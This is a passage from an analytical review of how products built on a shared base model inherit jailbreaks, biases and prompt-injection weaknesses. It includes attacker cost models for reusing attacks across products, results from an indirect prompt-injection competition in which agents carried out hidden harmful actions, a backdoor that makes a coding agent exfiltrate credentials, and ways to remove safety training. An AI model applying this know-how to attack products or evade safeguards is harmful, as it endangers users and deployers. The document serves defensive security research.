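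### A defence that secretly rearranges the weights

Tan and colleagues propose to prevent this inheritance by changing the parent's weights in two ways before fine-tuning, without changing its behaviour. The developer keeps the details secret, so an attacker can only study the public version.

Part of each layer computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple function that acts on each number separately. The developer shuffles the order of the intermediate numbers with a permutation matrix P and undoes the shuffle at the next step:

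W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The other change affects attention, the part of a layer that determines which earlier tokens matter by multiplying "query" numbers by "key" numbers. The developer multiplies the queries by random factors and divides the keys by the same factors, so the products stay the same. The developer also makes a similar pair of changes to the numbers that attention passes on.

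Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) designed the method in *Disrupting Model Merging* to stop other people from merging a published model into their own. It suits this purpose because merging adds up weights position by position and fails if the positions no longer match. However, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* that anyone with the protected weights can largely undo such changes by comparing those weights with the public parent's, so the protection lasts only while the protected weights stay private.

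The defence reportedly cut the transfer rate of the tuned jailbreak attack on derivatives of Llama 2 7B from 69.6% to 18.2%, compared with 54.6% under the best existing defence that Tan and colleagues tested. Across the eight families, the defence lowered rates to between 16.4% and 33.8%. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to guess its secret changes. The best of 10 guesses gave an average transfer rate of only 29.9% across three families.

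### Can later training account for the effect?

But a text jailbreak is an input attack. If the rearranged parent computes the same function as the original, Gupta and colleagues' proof implies that every text jailbreak must work equally well on both. Rearranging changes only the numbers inside each part of a layer, so Tan and colleagues' description of the rearranged model as having a different representational basis is true only there. The equation above shows that the output of that part is unchanged, and the same holds for attention. The representations passed between layers are also unchanged, so the proof's Q is the identity matrix. Any protection against text jailbreaks therefore has to develop during fine-tuning.

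The shuffle can't provide it. Let Pθ now stand for the whole model's weights in the new order. Since the order doesn't affect the loss, L(Pθ) = L(θ), and the gradient at Pθ is the original gradient in the new order. One training step then gives

Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

which is the ordinary fine-tuned model in the new order. The same holds after every later step. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves this for stochastic gradient descent and extends it to Adam, the most common type of optimiser, provided that the training examples come in the same batches. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) notes some exceptions, such as training that switches off a fixed set of units. Rounding could also cause small differences, but these hardly mattered when Chang and colleagues repeated their post-training.

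Rescaling is different, because it does affect training. Suppose one query weight q and one key weight k matter only through their product. The developer replaces them with aq and k/a. If g is the rate at which the loss changes with the product, one step of gradient descent changes the product by about

−ηg(a²q² + k²/a²)

When q = k = 1, the bracket is 2 if a = 1 and 4.25 if a = 2, so the rescaled model learns this product about twice as fast. With an optimiser like Adam, which evens out step sizes, it would learn about 1.25 times as fast. *Path-SGD* (2015) gives an example of two equivalent networks that compute very different functions after a single update. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) also finds that rescaling changes how fast a unit's incoming and outgoing weights turn relative to each other, though its full results cover only small two-layer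 networks.

Rescaling could therefore send fine-tuning in a different direction, but several of Tan and colleagues' results make it doubtful that the difference would be large enough. They fine-tuned for only one pass through the data, at a low learning rate. The protected and ordinary derivatives had nearly the same loss on test data and similar accuracy on maths problems (29.3% and 28.3%). According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), gradient descent tends to perform poorly when rescaling makes a unit's incoming and outgoing weights very unequal. The protected models trained normally, which suggests that the rescaling was mild.

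Tan and colleagues' other changes to the fine-tuning affected transfer much less, and even jailbreaks built on an unrelated base model often worked. Rescaling some of a model's weights probably gives no more protection than switching to a different base model.

One possible explanation is that the rescaling changes the function the model computes, though it was meant to preserve it. The Llama models rotate pairs of query numbers and pairs of key numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the random factors cancel only if both numbers in a pair have the same factor. If the developer draws a separate factor for each number, as the published formula allows, the rearranged model computes a different function even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might then restore its ordinary performance but not its response to particular jailbreaks.

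Two tests would help to settle this. The first is to try the jailbreaks on the rearranged parent before any fine-tuning, when they should work as well as on the original. If they fail at that stage, the defence works by changing the model's behaviour. If they fail only after fine-tuning, a mild rescaling has a much larger effect on which jailbreaks survive than the other evidence suggests. The second test is to apply the shuffle without the rescaling, which should leave the transfer rate at about 69.6%.

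## What system prompts, retrieval and filters change

Many products consist of a rented model with added instructions, documents and checks. Write θ for the model's weights, s for the system prompt, d for any retrieved documents and x for the user's message. The product then draws its answer y from the distribution

p_θ(y | s, d, x)

Two such products with the same base model have the same weights θ, so they run the same function. Apart from random sampling, their models can fail differently only if their inputs differ. Filters and permissions work outside the model, controlling which messages reach it and what happens to its answers.

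### Gender bias before and after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a model's gender bias remains when a developer adapts it with a prompt alone. They used four models already trained to follow instructions: two versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion weights), Falcon (40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them the pronoun could refer to either occupation, as in "the lawyer phoned the secretary because she was late", and in the other half it can refer to only one.

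The researchers first measured each model's own bias from how it continued plain text. Then they turned the sentences into multiple-choice questions, with "Unknown" as a third option, and asked them with and without worked examples in the prompt. The bias for an occupation o is

b_o = P(model picks o | male pronoun) − P(model picks o | female pronoun)

The size of a model's bias is the average of |b_o| over 40 occupations. The similarity between its bias patterns before and after prompting is the correlation between the two sets of b_o values.

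| Model | Bias before prompting | Prompt without examples | Prompt with three examples | Correlation, before and after (no examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25.7% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 0.97 |

The correlation for Mistral was also 0.98. The table leaves Mistral out because its published scores without examples are identical to Llama 3 8B's, which looks like a copying error.

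Prompting more than halved the bias of the largest model but hardly changed which occupations it treated as male or female. In Llama 3 8B, the reduction came entirely from unambiguous sentences, where bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3%. On ambiguous sentences, it rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%. The multiple-choice prompt apparently helped the model find the right answer where there was one, which left less room for bias. Two products built on this base could therefore get very different results in a fairness test if one handles mostly unambiguous cases and the other mostly ambiguous ones.

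These correlations don't show that another base model would avoid the bias. All four models' stereotypes matched the gender balance of the occupations in US employment statistics, so products with different base models would probably be biased in the same direction.

Sivakumar and colleagues also varied the examples in Llama 3 8B's prompt, using between 20 and 100. The size of the bias ranged from 15.1% to 30.8%, but its correlation with the original bias never fell below 0.90. Bias was lowest with 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes, with extra examples for the occupations where the model was most biased.

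The pattern was less stable for some other kinds of bias. On a question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. A correlation of 0.42 means the original bias accounts for only about 18% of the variation after prompting. The test has only two age groups (old and not old), so the high correlation for age shows little more than that the same group fared worse each time.

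### Instructions aimed at a bias

Asking a model to be fair reduces its bias only slightly. In an earlier version of *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) told Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality, and its bias fell from 27.8% to 25.8%. When they told it to embrace misogyny, its bias rose to 32.8%. Across all four models, the correlation with the original bias was at least 0.92 under every instruction.

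More specific prompts can change the pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues began each question with a statement that reversed the stereotypes, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The correlation became −0.62 in Llama 3 8B, −0.80 in Llama 3 70B and −0.56 in Mistral, but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon. Irrelevant statements, for example that all people are alive, had no such effect. Another method, which first replaces the original terms with neutral placeholders, cut Llama 3 8B's bias to 5.7% and its correlation to 0.69. In the other three models, the correlation remained between 0.88 and 0.95.

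So a developer who knows about a bias can sometimes reverse it with one sentence, much as developers who fine-tune can correct a known bias. Llama 3 8B still had a bias of 18.1% after the statement about "all" members of each occupation, so reversing a bias doesn't necessarily make a model fair. Two products with the same weights could therefore disadvantage different people.

### Safety reminders and inherited jailbreaks

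A system prompt can also remind the model to refuse harmful requests. Tan and colleagues tested this and other existing defences against the tuned jailbreaks they had built on parent models. The table gives the average transfer rates.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 67.2% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 69.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 67.2% |
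| Safety examples in the prompt | 67.4% | 74.0% | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 64.8% | 73.6% | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| Refusal examples in the fine-tuning data | 66.6% | 68.0% | 75.4% | 51.6% |

The reminder blocked about 7% of the jailbreaks that had worked on Llama 2's derivatives, and 3% of those that had worked on the derivatives of Llama 3 and DeepSeek. Using different reminders would also do little to stop the same jailbreaks from working on two products. Suppose two companies use the same Llama 2 derivative with different reminders, each of which lowers the jailbreak success rate from 69.6% to 64.8% without enabling new jailbreaks. Even if the reminders block entirely different jailbreaks, 60% of all those tried would still work on both products (69.6 − 4.8 − 4.8).

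A reminder is weak partly because the model has no way to enforce it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of rented models, points out that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens. Training may teach a model to prioritize the developer's instructions, but nothing in current models guarantees that it will. Products built on the same base also share any gaps in that training.

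### How much variety a prompt can add

Researchers have also used prompts to make a model's answers more varied. In an early test, described in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran had a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model review 742 books. They measured the share of books whose reviews were almost all positive (an average score above 0.95 out of 1). It was 82.1% with a plain prompt and 58.1% when the prompt asked for a review in the voice of a particular person, compared with 2.8% for human reviews. The persona prompt had less effect on newer models, lowering the share from 100% to 98.9% for GPT-3.5 and to 97.6% for GPT-4.

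Making the model choose its words more randomly didn't close the gap. At the highest randomness setting in the main tests, only about half of the chat model's reviews were still coherent, and only 39% were with personas. The raw Llama 2 model came much closer to human reviewers, at 5.9%, so most of the uniformity appears to have come from post-training.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models, mostly with 4 to 32 billion weights, and found that no model's personas varied as people do and that adding more personas didn't help. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, without a system prompt, to name one member of each of 96 categories. When asked for a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time. Parikh counted exact matches, which avoids a weakness of studies that score similarity of meaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence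 for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas passed one such study's threshold for near-identical answers. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this.

Two products can word their replies differently and still be wrong about the same fact, so varied answers don't show that their errors are independent. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question by comparing the effect of changing the prompt with that of changing the model. They asked seven models 1,666 questions on topics such as medical advice and salaries, and indicated the user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways. Answers correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between these ways of prompting, but only at 0.68 to 0.88 between models. However, the prompts differed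 much less than two companies' system prompts would, and the correlation between prompts fell as low as 0.73 when the models judged medical claims.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) directly measured how errors correlated among three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that judged whether a text supported a claim. One copy was prompted to act as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as a subject expert. Across six datasets, the correlation was 0.52 between sceptic and advocate, 0.65 between sceptic and expert, and 0.86 between advocate and expert. These correlations are the ρ in the joint-failure formula, so if each role were wrong on 20% of claims, the advocate and the expert would both be wrong on about 18%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

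The correlation between sceptic and advocate ranged from 0.98 on one dataset to 0.29 on another, so a different role can make one model's errors diverge considerably, but not reliably. Ji also tried eight versions of the prompts on 120 new claims, and the panel got 49 of them wrong with every version. The copies read one another's arguments during the test, which may have made their errors more alike.

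Two other experiments found a benefit from varied prompts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that 12 prompts about different aspects of a proof worked better than the best single prompt repeated 12 times, because the votes were less correlated. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), a more distinct set of personas made errors that were 19% less correlated. The prompts in both experiments asked the model to look for different things, whereas two companies' system prompts may differ mainly in tone and subject. If so, they would probably reduce the correlation between errors less.

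### What retrieval can and cannot separate

No published experiment seems to have measured how retrieval changes the correlation between two products' errors. The likely effect depends on why the products fail. Retrieval can supply a fact that is missing or outdated in the base model, but the product still relies on that model to interpret and use the retrieved text.

Suppose a base model doesn't know the answers to 10% of questions, so two products built on it both fail on those. Each company adds retrieval, which finds 80% of the missing answers, but the model misreads documents on another 3% of questions, in the same way in both products. Each product now fails on 5% of questions. If their searches miss answers independently, both fail on 3.4% (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 for missing answers, plus the 3%). If they search the same collection and miss the same answers, both fail on the full 5%. Retrieval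 has then halved the joint failures but left the correlation between errors at 1.

A product that retrieved corrected texts would have a good chance of avoiding the outdated facts that models share. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions whose answers had changed when an authority corrected a published text. Without documents, five models gave the uncorrected answer in 57 of the 127 cases where they committed to either version. All five did so on three questions. If the models had erred independently, at their average rate over all questions, about 0.02 such questions would have been expected.

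A model's failure to use a retrieved document is harder to fix. According to *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights often failed even when the passage contained the answer, and in 61% of those failures its output had no meaningful connection to the passage. *CLADE* (2026) reports that models gave more wrong answers when the retrieved pages covered a related subject but lacked the answer than when the pages were irrelevant. This happened in every model with 7 or 8 billion weights, so a misleading page could affect products built on different base models.

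Models that read the same documents tend to fail on the same ones. *EpiLens* (2026) compared two related Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 122 scientific papers. Pro misidentified the location of the research at least once for 12 papers, and Flash also did so for 11 of these. Flash made such errors on 23 papers, so chance would predict an overlap of about two. The overlap was proportionally much smaller for errors about the type of paper, which Flash made on 11 of the 24 papers where Pro did. Some papers are presumably hard for any reader, and without a test of unrelated models, the result can't show how much the models' common origin matters.

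A model may also follow instructions that it finds in a document. Retrieval doesn't remove this weakness from a base model, and it creates more opportunities for harm.

### Documents as a shared dependency

Products that search the same collection can all pick up its errors, whatever their base models. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) describes a test of French tax law whose makers found that retrieval systems cited the current version of a law when a different version applied. Products searching the same collection would probably make this mistake on the same questions. Models may also make it from memory. Without retrieval, 32.6% of the wrong answers from 11 models matched only amounts from other versions of the law. That share fell to 21.4% when Feng also checked the other amounts in the correct version, so a matching amount doesn't prove where an answer came from.

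Separate sources may be less independent than they appear. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared a fixed archive with filtered web search. Retrieval improved the forecasts of all eight models, but the two sources helped by similar amounts, and combining them added little. *Ask Again* (2026) compared lists of recommendations from repeated requests to ChatGPT. When the search query was the same, two lists had a similarity of 0.82 (on a scale from 0 to 1) if they cited the same websites and 0.77 if they cited different ones.

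Sources can affect the wording of an answer much more than its meaning. In an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) reports that 74.8% of answer pairs about small communities were nearly identical when the tool retrieved the same sources, compared with 0.01% when it didn't. But where the typical overlap between sources fell from 0.60 to 0.43, average similarity in meaning fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

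The base model can also influence which documents a product finds. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries 67% of the time when the underlying model recommended that brand without searching, and 11% otherwise. Two products that let the same base model write their queries could therefore retrieve similar pages even if they use different search engines.

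Some of the pages that retrieval returns may have been written by language models. In simulations for *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), AI-written pages made up half of the collection but more than 68% of what the search returned. Accuracy stayed at about 70%, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the imbalance. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a related feedback loop, in which a model's answers grew more alike as the search returned more documents that the model had written.

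### Filters and permissions

A model failure harms someone only if the rest of the product lets it through. An input filter blocks suspicious requests before they reach the model, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Suppose two products' models comply with the same 10% of harmful requests, and each product's output filter misses a tenth of the harmful answers. Each product gives a harmful answer to 1% of harmful requests. Both products fail on the same request 0.1% of the time if the filters' misses are independent, 0.55% if the misses correlate at 0.5, and 1% if the filters always miss answers to the same requests.

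Permissions limit what a model can do, whatever output it produces. The backdoor that Zhan and colleagues planted made a coding agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. A product that denied the agent access to credentials, or blocked connections to unknown addresses, would not leak the file even if its model failed in the same way. Ordinary code enforces these limits, whereas a system prompt works only if the model follows it. But a coding agent that can't download anything or run programs can't do much of its job.

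There is little evidence about how well these measures work in real products. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested defences on commercial services less than half as often as attacks.

### When the checker shares a base

Many filters are themselves language models, and a filter with the same base as the model it checks may miss the answers that the model gets wrong. If two companies' filters share a base, both may let through the same harmful content even if their main models are unrelated. Kim and colleagues conclude more generally that correlated errors make it less useful to have one model judge another.

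A filter may still be useful if it shares a base with the main model. The probe results from Cao and colleagues suggest that such a filter might catch plain harmful requests that the main model accepts. They don't show that it would also catch jailbreaks, which disguise the request.

Choosing a checker from another model family does not guarantee independent errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model with 27 billion weights were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The second stage of checking helped most when its errors were least like those of the judge it replaced. It raised accuracy by 10.0 percentage points where error similarity was 0.34 and by 3.0 points where it was 0.65, though the comparison involved only six setups.

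A company could instead choose a checker by testing candidates. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write by compressing pairs of their responses together, since similar texts compress better as a pair. Groups of five models selected for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority voting than random groups of similar ability. The method needs only the models' responses, so it works even when companies keep their base models secret.

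People may be the most independent checkers available. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) used κ to compare which questions about a document collection people and AI systems got right. κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it equals ρ when the two being compared are equally accurate. κ was about 0.4 to 0.6 between AI systems of similar ability, but only 0.06 to 0.24 between people and any of the systems. If an agent and its reviewer are each wrong on 20% of questions, both are wrong on 12% at a κ of 0.5 and on 6.4% at 0.15. But these people answered the questions themselves, and a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may be more inclined to accept it and so share more of its errors.

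## What an attacker gains by targeting a shared base model

Filters, permissions and independent checkers make a product harder to attack, but a shared base model makes it easier, because an attacker can search for a weakness once and try it on every product built on that base. How much effort this saves depends on how many products there are, how often an attack found on the base works on them, and how hard it would be to attack each one separately.

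### A simple cost model

Suppose n products share a base model, and one search for an attack costs C, whether the attacker searches on the base or on a single product. An attack found on the base works on any given product with probability t, averaged over all searches, including those that find nothing. A search against one product works on that product with probability s. The average number of products broken per search is nt if the attacker reuses attacks from the base, and s if the attacker targets products separately. Each success therefore costs C/(nt) or C/s on average, and reuse is cheaper when

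n > s/t

The jailbreak experiments by Tan and colleagues provide values for both probabilities. For derivatives of Llama 2 7B and the standard attack method, GCG, t was 0.244 and s was 0.474. At these rates, reusing an attack found on the base breaks more products per search than separate attacks once there are two products, because the break-even number is 1.9 (0.474/0.244). With 50 products, one search on the base breaks 12.2 on average, compared with 0.47 for a search against a single product. GCG took about 10 minutes to produce an attack. Counting only search time, reuse across the 50 products would break one about every 49 seconds, and separate attacks would break one about every 21 minutes.

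In all eight model families that Tan and colleagues tested, reuse starts to take less effort at somewhere between two and four products. The same is true for two other sets of harmful requests. Heavier fine-tuning would probably lower t, but even if t were only 0.01, reuse would still take less effort with 48 products.

The comparison unfairly favors separate attacks in one respect, because Tan and colleagues measured s with full access to each derivative's weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Three ready-made jailbreak methods that need no weights succeeded on 0%, 0% and 17.4% of requests against the same derivatives. An attacker who can download the base but not the product might therefore do better by using the base to search for attacks, even if there is only one product to attack.

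### What each extra success is worth

The model treats every broken product as an equal gain, which is wrong for many jailbreaks. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one product to comply. If the base model's weights are public, that person may be able to remove its safety training and not need a product at all. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

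An attacker gains more from breaking many products when each one holds something different, such as its own customers' files or accounts. To reach these, the attacker has to make a product misuse its tools, which is harder than getting it to answer a forbidden question, and t could be quite different for such attacks. The figure of 12.2 illustrates how reuse multiplies successes, but it doesn't predict how many companies one attacker could steal from.

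### The average and the spread

Correlation between the products' failures doesn't change the average number of successes. Each product adds t to the average whatever happens to the others, so the total is always nt. Correlation changes the spread. If every pair of products has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number of successes is

nt(1 − t)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The table applies this to the 50 products with t = 0.244.

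| How the products' failures are related | Average broken per search | Standard deviation | Searches that break nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.2 | 3.0 | about 1 in a million |
| Related only through success on the base | 12.2 | 13.7 | 55% |
| Identical | 12.2 | 21.5 | 76% |

The independent case can't occur with these data, because a reused attack had to work on the parent too, and GCG broke Llama 2 7B on only 45% of requests. So at least 55% of searches yield no reusable attack, while the rest break 27 of the 50 products on average. This alone gives a ρ of about 0.39. Any weaknesses that only some derivatives share would raise it further.

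A patient attacker has little reason to care how much the number of broken products varies from one attack to the next. Even if all 50 products always failed together, ten independent searches would have a 94% chance of finding at least one attack that broke them all. That variation matters much more to an insurer that covers several of the products, or to a customer who keeps one in reserve in case another fails.

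### Costs and advantages that the formula omits

An attacker has to deliver an attack as well as find it, for example by opening an account or publishing a page that the product will read. Suppose delivery to one product costs a, and the attacker first tests every attack in private and delivers only those that work there. The number of successes per unit of cost is then

nt / (C + 0.45na) with reuse, and s / (C + sa) with separate attacks

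because 45% of the searches on the base produce something worth delivering. If delivery is free, reuse is 26 times as efficient with 50 products. If delivery costs a tenth as much as a search, it is about 8 times as efficient, and if the two cost the same, only 1.6 times. Once delivery costs more than about 2.4 times as much as a search, separate attacks are cheaper, because they don't waste deliveries on products that resist. A shared base therefore helps most when finding the attack is the expensive part.

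Open weights make searching for an attack safer as well as cheaper. Toh and Jain point out that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the number of requests and cut off an abusive customer, but can do none of this for a downloaded copy. An attacker can fail thousands of times on a private copy without anyone noticing, then try an attack that already works on the base model against the real products.

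The base may also be harder to attack than the products. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker who can target either one AI agent or a component that many agents share. In this model, the shared component is harder to break and carries a higher expected penalty for being caught. Under these assumptions, a rational attacker switches to the shared component once the number of agents passes a threshold, and puts in more effort as the number grows. Better defences raise the threshold. In the Llama 2 example, if a search on the base took 20 times as much work as a search on a product, reusing its result would take less work than searching on each product only with at least 39 products, instead of two. These results rest on assumptions about attackers rather than observations of them.

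An attack on a base model can affect products that don't exist yet. A jailbreak found today may work on a derivative released next year. A backdoor can also carry over to later products, though further training may weaken it, and the attacker has to plant it before knowing how many companies will adopt the model. Since a small fraction of models account for nearly all downloads, most poisoned models would affect hardly anyone, but a popular one could continue to affect new victims for as long as developers built on it.

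To reuse an attack, the attacker must also know which base model a product uses. Some companies advertise it, and Tan and colleagues cite methods that infer it from a product's answers with over 90% accuracy. If an attacker guesses correctly with probability q, and attacks built on the wrong base never work, reuse saves effort when n > s/(qt). An attacker who was right only half the time would therefore need four products instead of two.

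Filters reduce both kinds of attack, but an attacker who studies one product can also study its filter. If filters stopped 90% of reused attacks and none of the separate ones, an attacker who reused one attack against 50 products would still average 1.2 successes per search, compared with 0.47 for separate attacks. Monitoring may be a bigger obstacle to reuse, because any of the 50 companies could notice the attack. If each independently had a 5% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one did would be 92%. Detection by one company protects the others only if that company warns them in time.

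### Attacks that don't need a common base

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities. If they do, an attacker can reuse attacks across products with different bases, so targeting a shared base gives the attacker less of an added advantage than the cost model implies.

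A public competition in prompt injection provides the best test. Prompt injection means inserting instructions into a model's input so that the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions in something the model will read during its task, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a program. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 indirect attempts against 13 leading models. The models acted as agents in 41 scenarios, such as sorting a user's email or reviewing code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in the final reply.

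The participants found 8,648 successful attacks. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because most attempts failed, an attacker benefits from private trials, since on a live product the company could see every failed attempt.

The organisers then chose up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, 2,679 in all. They reran these on 15 models, though four can't read images and so received only 2,449. The attacks worked on 2.5% of tries against Claude Opus 4.5 and on 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable target.

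How well an attack transferred depended strongly on which model it had originally broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL succeeded on 25% to 64% of tries against the more vulnerable models, but never on Claude Opus 4.5 and only 1% of the time on the related Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights for others to build on, so a shared base can't explain why attacks carried over from Claude to eight other companies' models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

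The earlier model of attacker effort applies here too. One success against Claude Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts. At the competition's overall success rate of 3.2%, 200 attempts would have produced about six successes. An attack that works on 44% of other models would make up the difference by succeeding on six or seven out of 15. So if enough products are worth attacking, an attacker can gain by starting with the most robust model, even when the products are unrelated to it.

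The 44 attacks are an extreme sample, however, since an attack qualified only if it had worked on the hardest target. Participants also had advantages that attackers normally lack. They saw the whole conversation that came before the attack, knew exactly which action to cause, and faced no filters. They could also adapt an attack that worked on one model to another, which would make transfer look more common. Each rerun was a single try, and attacks often failed the second time even on the model they had originally broken. On the Claude and GPT models, these repeats succeeded at least 50% of the time. The strongest attacks therefore worked about as reliably on other companies' models as many attacks did on the models they were built for.

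Each attack was also rerun with the same tools and task as in its original scenario, whereas two real products would differ in both. But some attacks needed little adjustment to work in other scenarios. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

All the models in the test are at least a year old, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. The same attacks worked in 45% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

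### What the common base adds

If an attack also works on a share u of products with other bases, a common base adds n(t − u) to the attacker's gain, rather than nt. Dziemian and colleagues' main results don't separate pairs of models that share a base from pairs that don't, so they can't show how large t − u is for prompt injection.

The GCG jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues built on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna had a success rate of 40.2% on derivatives of Llama 2 7B and an average of 9.2% across the other seven families. At those rates, an attacker could expect to break roughly 20 of 50 products built on Llama 2 7B, but only about 5 of 50 spread evenly over the other families. The shared base therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the successes. It would account for far less with an attack like the 44 that broke Claude Opus 4.5, for which u is at least 0.44.

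Training on a common model's output could narrow the difference further. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured shared vulnerability by counting how many distinct attacks it takes to break every model in a group. Their program looks for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. The count ranges from 1, if a single attack works on every model, to the number of models, if each needs its own attack. The program can miss good attacks, so the true number may be lower.

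To break all eight models in a group from five developers, an attacker would need an average of 5.41 attacks per harmful request. That number fell to 4.07 after researchers trained all eight on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.82 after further training on text from Claude Opus 4.6. In a less varied group of five Qwen models and one Llama model, it fell from 3.26 to 3.07 and then to 1.73. After both rounds of training, an attacker would need 29% fewer attacks to break the first group and 47% fewer to break the second.

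Some of this decline probably reflects weaker models rather than shared weaknesses, because models that are easier to break individually are also easier to break together. In ten smaller models, training on R1's text lowered individual robustness by 5.3% and the group measure by 15.0%, so weaker models don't seem to be the whole explanation. Comparing these models with ones that each learned from a different teacher would help settle this.

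### Real incidents

The results so far come from experiments and a competition. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a real attack on a component that many AI products share. Attackers tampered with the software package for YOLO, a popular family of models that detect objects in images, so that it ran cryptocurrency-mining malware before loading a model. The attack shows that attackers do target shared components, but the fault was in the code around the models, and nothing the models had learned contributed to it.

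Dziemian and colleagues also cite demonstrations of prompt injection against real products (Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin). The demonstrations were separate, so they don't show that one attack worked on all three products or that a shared base model made them vulnerable.

In neither example did one weakness in a base model's learned behaviour harm the users of several products. Such a case might be hard to recognise, because each company would investigate its own failure, and outsiders who didn't know that the products shared a base would have little reason to connect the failures. The lack of a clear example here is therefore only weak evidence that attackers don't exploit shared bases.

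### One repair for many products

A shared base can also help defenders, because one repair can protect many products. If a repair costs R and a share v of the n products adopt it, the cost per protected product is R/(vn). Testing can be shared too. If a thorough security test of a base model costs $1 million, fifty companies that build on it could pay $20,000 each, while few of them could afford the test alone. A well-tested shared base may therefore be safer than 50 separate ones that nobody has examined properly, even if its remaining flaws affect every product built on it.

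How long an attacker can benefit from a flaw in a shared base model depends on how repairs reach the products built on it. A product that rents access to a hosted model can receive a repair as soon as the provider updates the model. A derivative has its own copy of the weights, and Toh and Jain note that the original developer cannot update that copy and may not know it exists. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) describes the same difference in the software that connects applications to AI models. Applications that import a shared library can get a correction through a routine update, but applications built from copied example code may keep the fault after the original is corrected.

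Adopting a repaired base can also be expensive. According to *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), developers normally have to repeat their fine-tuning for each new release of the base. The paper proposes a shortcut that uses the task vectors described earlier:

new product = new base + (old product − old base)

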